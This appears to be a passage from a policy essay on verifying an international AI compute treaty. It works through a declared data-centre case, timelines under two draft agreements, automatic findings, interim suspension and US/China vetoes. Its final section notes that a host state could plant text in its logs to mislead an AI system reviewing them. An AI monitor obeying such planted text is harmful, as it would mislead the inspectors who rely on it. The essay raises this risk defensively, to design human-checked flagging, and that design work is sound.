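Jurisdictional certification, which researchers proposed in 2023 for civilian AI, would largely avoid accusations. An international organisation would certify that a country's rules and enforcement met a common standard, and other countries would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Each country would have to show that it deserved its certificate, and the organisation would decide whether it did. This suits cases of weak regulation much better than a secret government training run, because a state can have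 excellent laws for its companies and break them itself.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also discusses monitoring whole jurisdictions, and a more intrusive option modelled on the IAEA, in which inspectors would visit large data centres. It concentrates on what such an organisation would do and does not set out a procedure for finding a breach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would oversee audits above a compute threshold and could pause development they judged too risky. This power would not extend to ruling on a state's compliance, so somebody would still have to decide whether a government that ignored a pause had broken the treaty.

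*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued for an international organisation with binding authority to settle disputes, but predicted that it would begin as a forum for debate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) still listed what an international AI body should decide, and how, as a subject for future work.

### A case at a declared data centre

Suppose that a government has declared a data centre with 1,000 H100s. The site is sensitive, so foreign inspectors normally see only its electricity use and a count of the hours its chips are busy. Over 30 days, the count reaches 720,000 chip-hours, which means that every chip was working the whole time. If the chips were training a model at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they performed

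1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the run was just over the limit. The host has reported no training. It claims the chips were doing inference with a model that the treaty allows.

Whether 40 per cent is the right figure hardly matters under either draft, because any unreported training run above 10²² FLOP is a breach, and this cluster could complete one in about seven hours. The accuser therefore only needs to show that about 1 per cent of the month's work went into training a model. Inspectors would very probably detect a false share of that size by regenerating 300 randomly chosen answers from the declared inference. This check works only if the operator has kept the requests and answers, and neither draft specifies how long it must keep them.

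Even if the host truthfully claims that its chips were running inference, it may still have breached the agreement. The chips could have been producing text that another site used to train a model, or running an AI system that did forbidden research. When MIRI wrote its draft in 2025, it thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for such research to be a serious problem. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a council would have to determine what the model was working on, which is harder to verify than whether it was being trained.

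The table follows the case under both drafts, where the host sits on the council and the other big power accuses the host of a breach. The drafts set only the 36-hour, five-day and 24-hour time limits. The other intervals are guesses that assume everyone acts quickly.

| Day | MIRI's draft | *Tentative Draft* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The accuser files its complaint | The same |
| 1½ | The host must have acknowledged it | The same |
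| 5 | The host must have explained; it says "inference" | The same |
| 6 | The host can block an inspection | Eight of the 15 members can order one |
| 7 | If the host agreed to the inspection, it opens the site | The host must open the site |
| 7–10 | Inspectors regenerate a sample of the work | The same |
| 12 | The host can block a finding | A majority can make one |

Under MIRI's draft, the case could end on day 6 without establishing whether there was a breach. The accuser would still have its own intelligence and all the technical body's data, and it could publish its conclusions, give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, or take Protective Actions. If the data centre were in a third country, both powers would have to agree to inspect it, so that country could avoid inspection with the support of either one.

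Under the *Tentative Draft*, a decision on a breach could be made in 12 days. The host state could vote in its own case but not veto the result. The text leaves some doubt about how many votes a finding needs, because it requires only "a majority" and a quorum of two-thirds. If a majority of those present is enough, six states could find a breach at a meeting of ten.

The 12-day procedure is shorter than the 30-day training run, but in this case the complaint came only after the run had ended, so the finding would arrive on the 42nd day after training began. If inspectors had noticed odd power readings on the second day, the same procedure would have finished with more than two weeks of training left. But at the same efficiency, a larger cluster of 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, before the host's explanation is due. MIRI's commentary acknowledges that the five-day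 deadline may have to be shorter.

The 1,000 chips could have completed 37 of these month-long runs, one after another, between the exile group's disclosure about Iran in August 2002 and the IAEA Board's first finding in September 2005.

### Should some findings be automatic?

Findings would be faster if they followed automatically from a fixed criterion, without a vote. MIRI chose numerical limits partly to avoid disputes over what words mean, but the council in its proposal could still decide whether to find a violation. An automatic rule would have treated South Korea and Egypt the same way as Romania. It would also commit the council in advance, which deters cheating better than a promise to judge each case on its merits.

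The main objection to an automatic rule is that measurements can be imprecise even when the limit is exact. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer carries out an approved run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP. If inspectors estimate the total from chip-hours with a standard error of one-eighth, their estimate will exceed the limit about 19 per cent of the time, and the rule would then find the developer's government in breach.

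The limits that define a breach can also change. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would require parties to meet at least once a year to review the threshold. The technical body in MIRI's draft agreement could change thresholds immediately, for up to 30 days, if waiting posed a security risk. The draft has no rule for training runs already under way, so a run that was legal when it started could become a breach before it finished.

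These objections apply much less to facts that inspectors can observe than to estimates and changing limits. An undeclared cluster of 500 H100s, a site still closed 24 hours after the council ordered an inspection, or an unreported large run could each produce a finding automatically, unless the host showed within a few days that the observation was wrong. The council would still use its judgment on compute estimates and on whether research was forbidden. It would also have to decide how serious each automatic finding was, since clusters of 17 and 17,000 H100s would both trigger one.

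### Stopping the work while the case is open

MIRI's draft has three rules for interim suspension, which means stopping suspected work before anyone has decided whether it was illegal. The technical body can pause a training run if monitoring shows worrying abilities. A state that discovers an illegal run on its territory must halt it until the technical body approves it. If the technical body cannot be sure enough that chips are not doing forbidden work, the operator must switch them off. The third rule fits the data centre case and puts the burden of proof on the host. But a host on the council could presumably veto the technical body's assessment, so the rule is weakest against the states with the most chips.

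The case for suspension is that some breaches cannot be undone. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can easily download, copy and modify many advanced models. Once a model has spread, nobody can recall it the way inspectors can lock up illegal uranium, even when they find it late.

Suspension is also cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. If stopping the work costs S and prevents a loss of H when the accusation is true, which has probability p, it is worthwhile when

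p × H > S

Renting 1,000 chips for 12 days at $2 an hour each costs $576,000. Even at a 5 per cent chance of a breach, suspension pays off if the completed run would do more than about $11.5 million of harm. This calculation includes only the rent, and an innocent host may lose much more.

Suspending work during an inspection can also hurt an honest host more than a guilty one. A guilty host can save its half-trained model and resume later, losing little except time, while an honest host that was running inference has to cut off its users. A rival could exploit this by filing one complaint after another. Both drafts allow up to 20 inspections a year, so if each brought a 12-day suspension, a site could be idle for 240 days.

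A better order would slow the connections between the chips instead of switching the chips off. MIRI's commentary explains that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference. A host that really was running inference could therefore keep serving most of its users, while a large training run would nearly stop. The method is imperfect because companies also spread very large models over many chips for inference, and developers may learn to train over slow connections, which is why the draft restricts research on this. Even so, it is unusually well suited to a dispute over whether chips are running training or inference. The order should lapse after two weeks unless inspectors report evidence of a breach.

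### Should the United States and China each be able to block a finding?

MIRI defends the two vetoes by arguing that no agreement can work without both countries, and that neither will join one that doesn't protect its interests. A small council can also change the rules quickly. Each country runs its own verification and receives everything the technical body learns, so neither needs a council vote to know what the other is doing. New START worked in much the same way.

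Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose such agreements altogether. They argue that the two countries are investing huge sums in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. The main weakness of the *Tentative Draft* is that a government that sees AI this way would be very unlikely to let 14 other states vote on whether inspectors may enter its military data centres.

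But the vetoes let the two states whose compliance matters most block any finding against themselves, while every other party has to accept their judgement. The vetoes also make force more likely, because a state that is convinced of a breach gains nothing by waiting for a finding that the accused can always block. The draft lets it act on "credible evidence" alone. The accused would dispute that evidence, and nobody would have the authority to decide who was right.

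The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop an inspection. In an AI agreement with a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote, and barring only the accused would let the accuser decide alone. The council would need other members for either rule to work. The two powers might accept a compromise in which each could block a formal finding, but neither could block an inspection of a declared site or the publication of what inspectors found there. Other countries could then judge for themselves whether a breach had occurred. Both governments might still refuse, because a published report could damage them almost as much as a formal finding.

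### AI systems as assistants

Neither draft gives AI systems a role in weighing the evidence, though they could help with the data centre case. A month of logs from 1,000 chips is far more than a few inspectors can read in three days. An AI system could read them all on a machine that both sides guard and report only the numbers of suspicious jobs, so no foreign official would see the rest.

There are good reasons not to give AI systems a larger role in judging breaches. The best systems come mostly from American and Chinese companies, so a company from one of the states most likely to be accused would probably have built the system that judged the case. The host controls the logs and could plant text in them to mislead the system. Each side could use its own model, but two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so matching findings would be weak evidence that either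 was right. Diplomats might also defer to a fluent report that they could not check.

These dangers are much smaller if the AI only flags suspicious jobs and people check them. Suppose the logs list 50,000 jobs and the system picks out the 200 that look most like disguised training. Inspectors rerun those 200 and a random sample of the rest, in case the system missed something, and the council relies only on the results of the reruns. A mistake by the system could then waste the inspectors' time or cause them to miss a breach, but it could not by itself produce a false finding. Before any real case, both governments could test the system on old logs in which they had hidden some training runs, and count how many it found.
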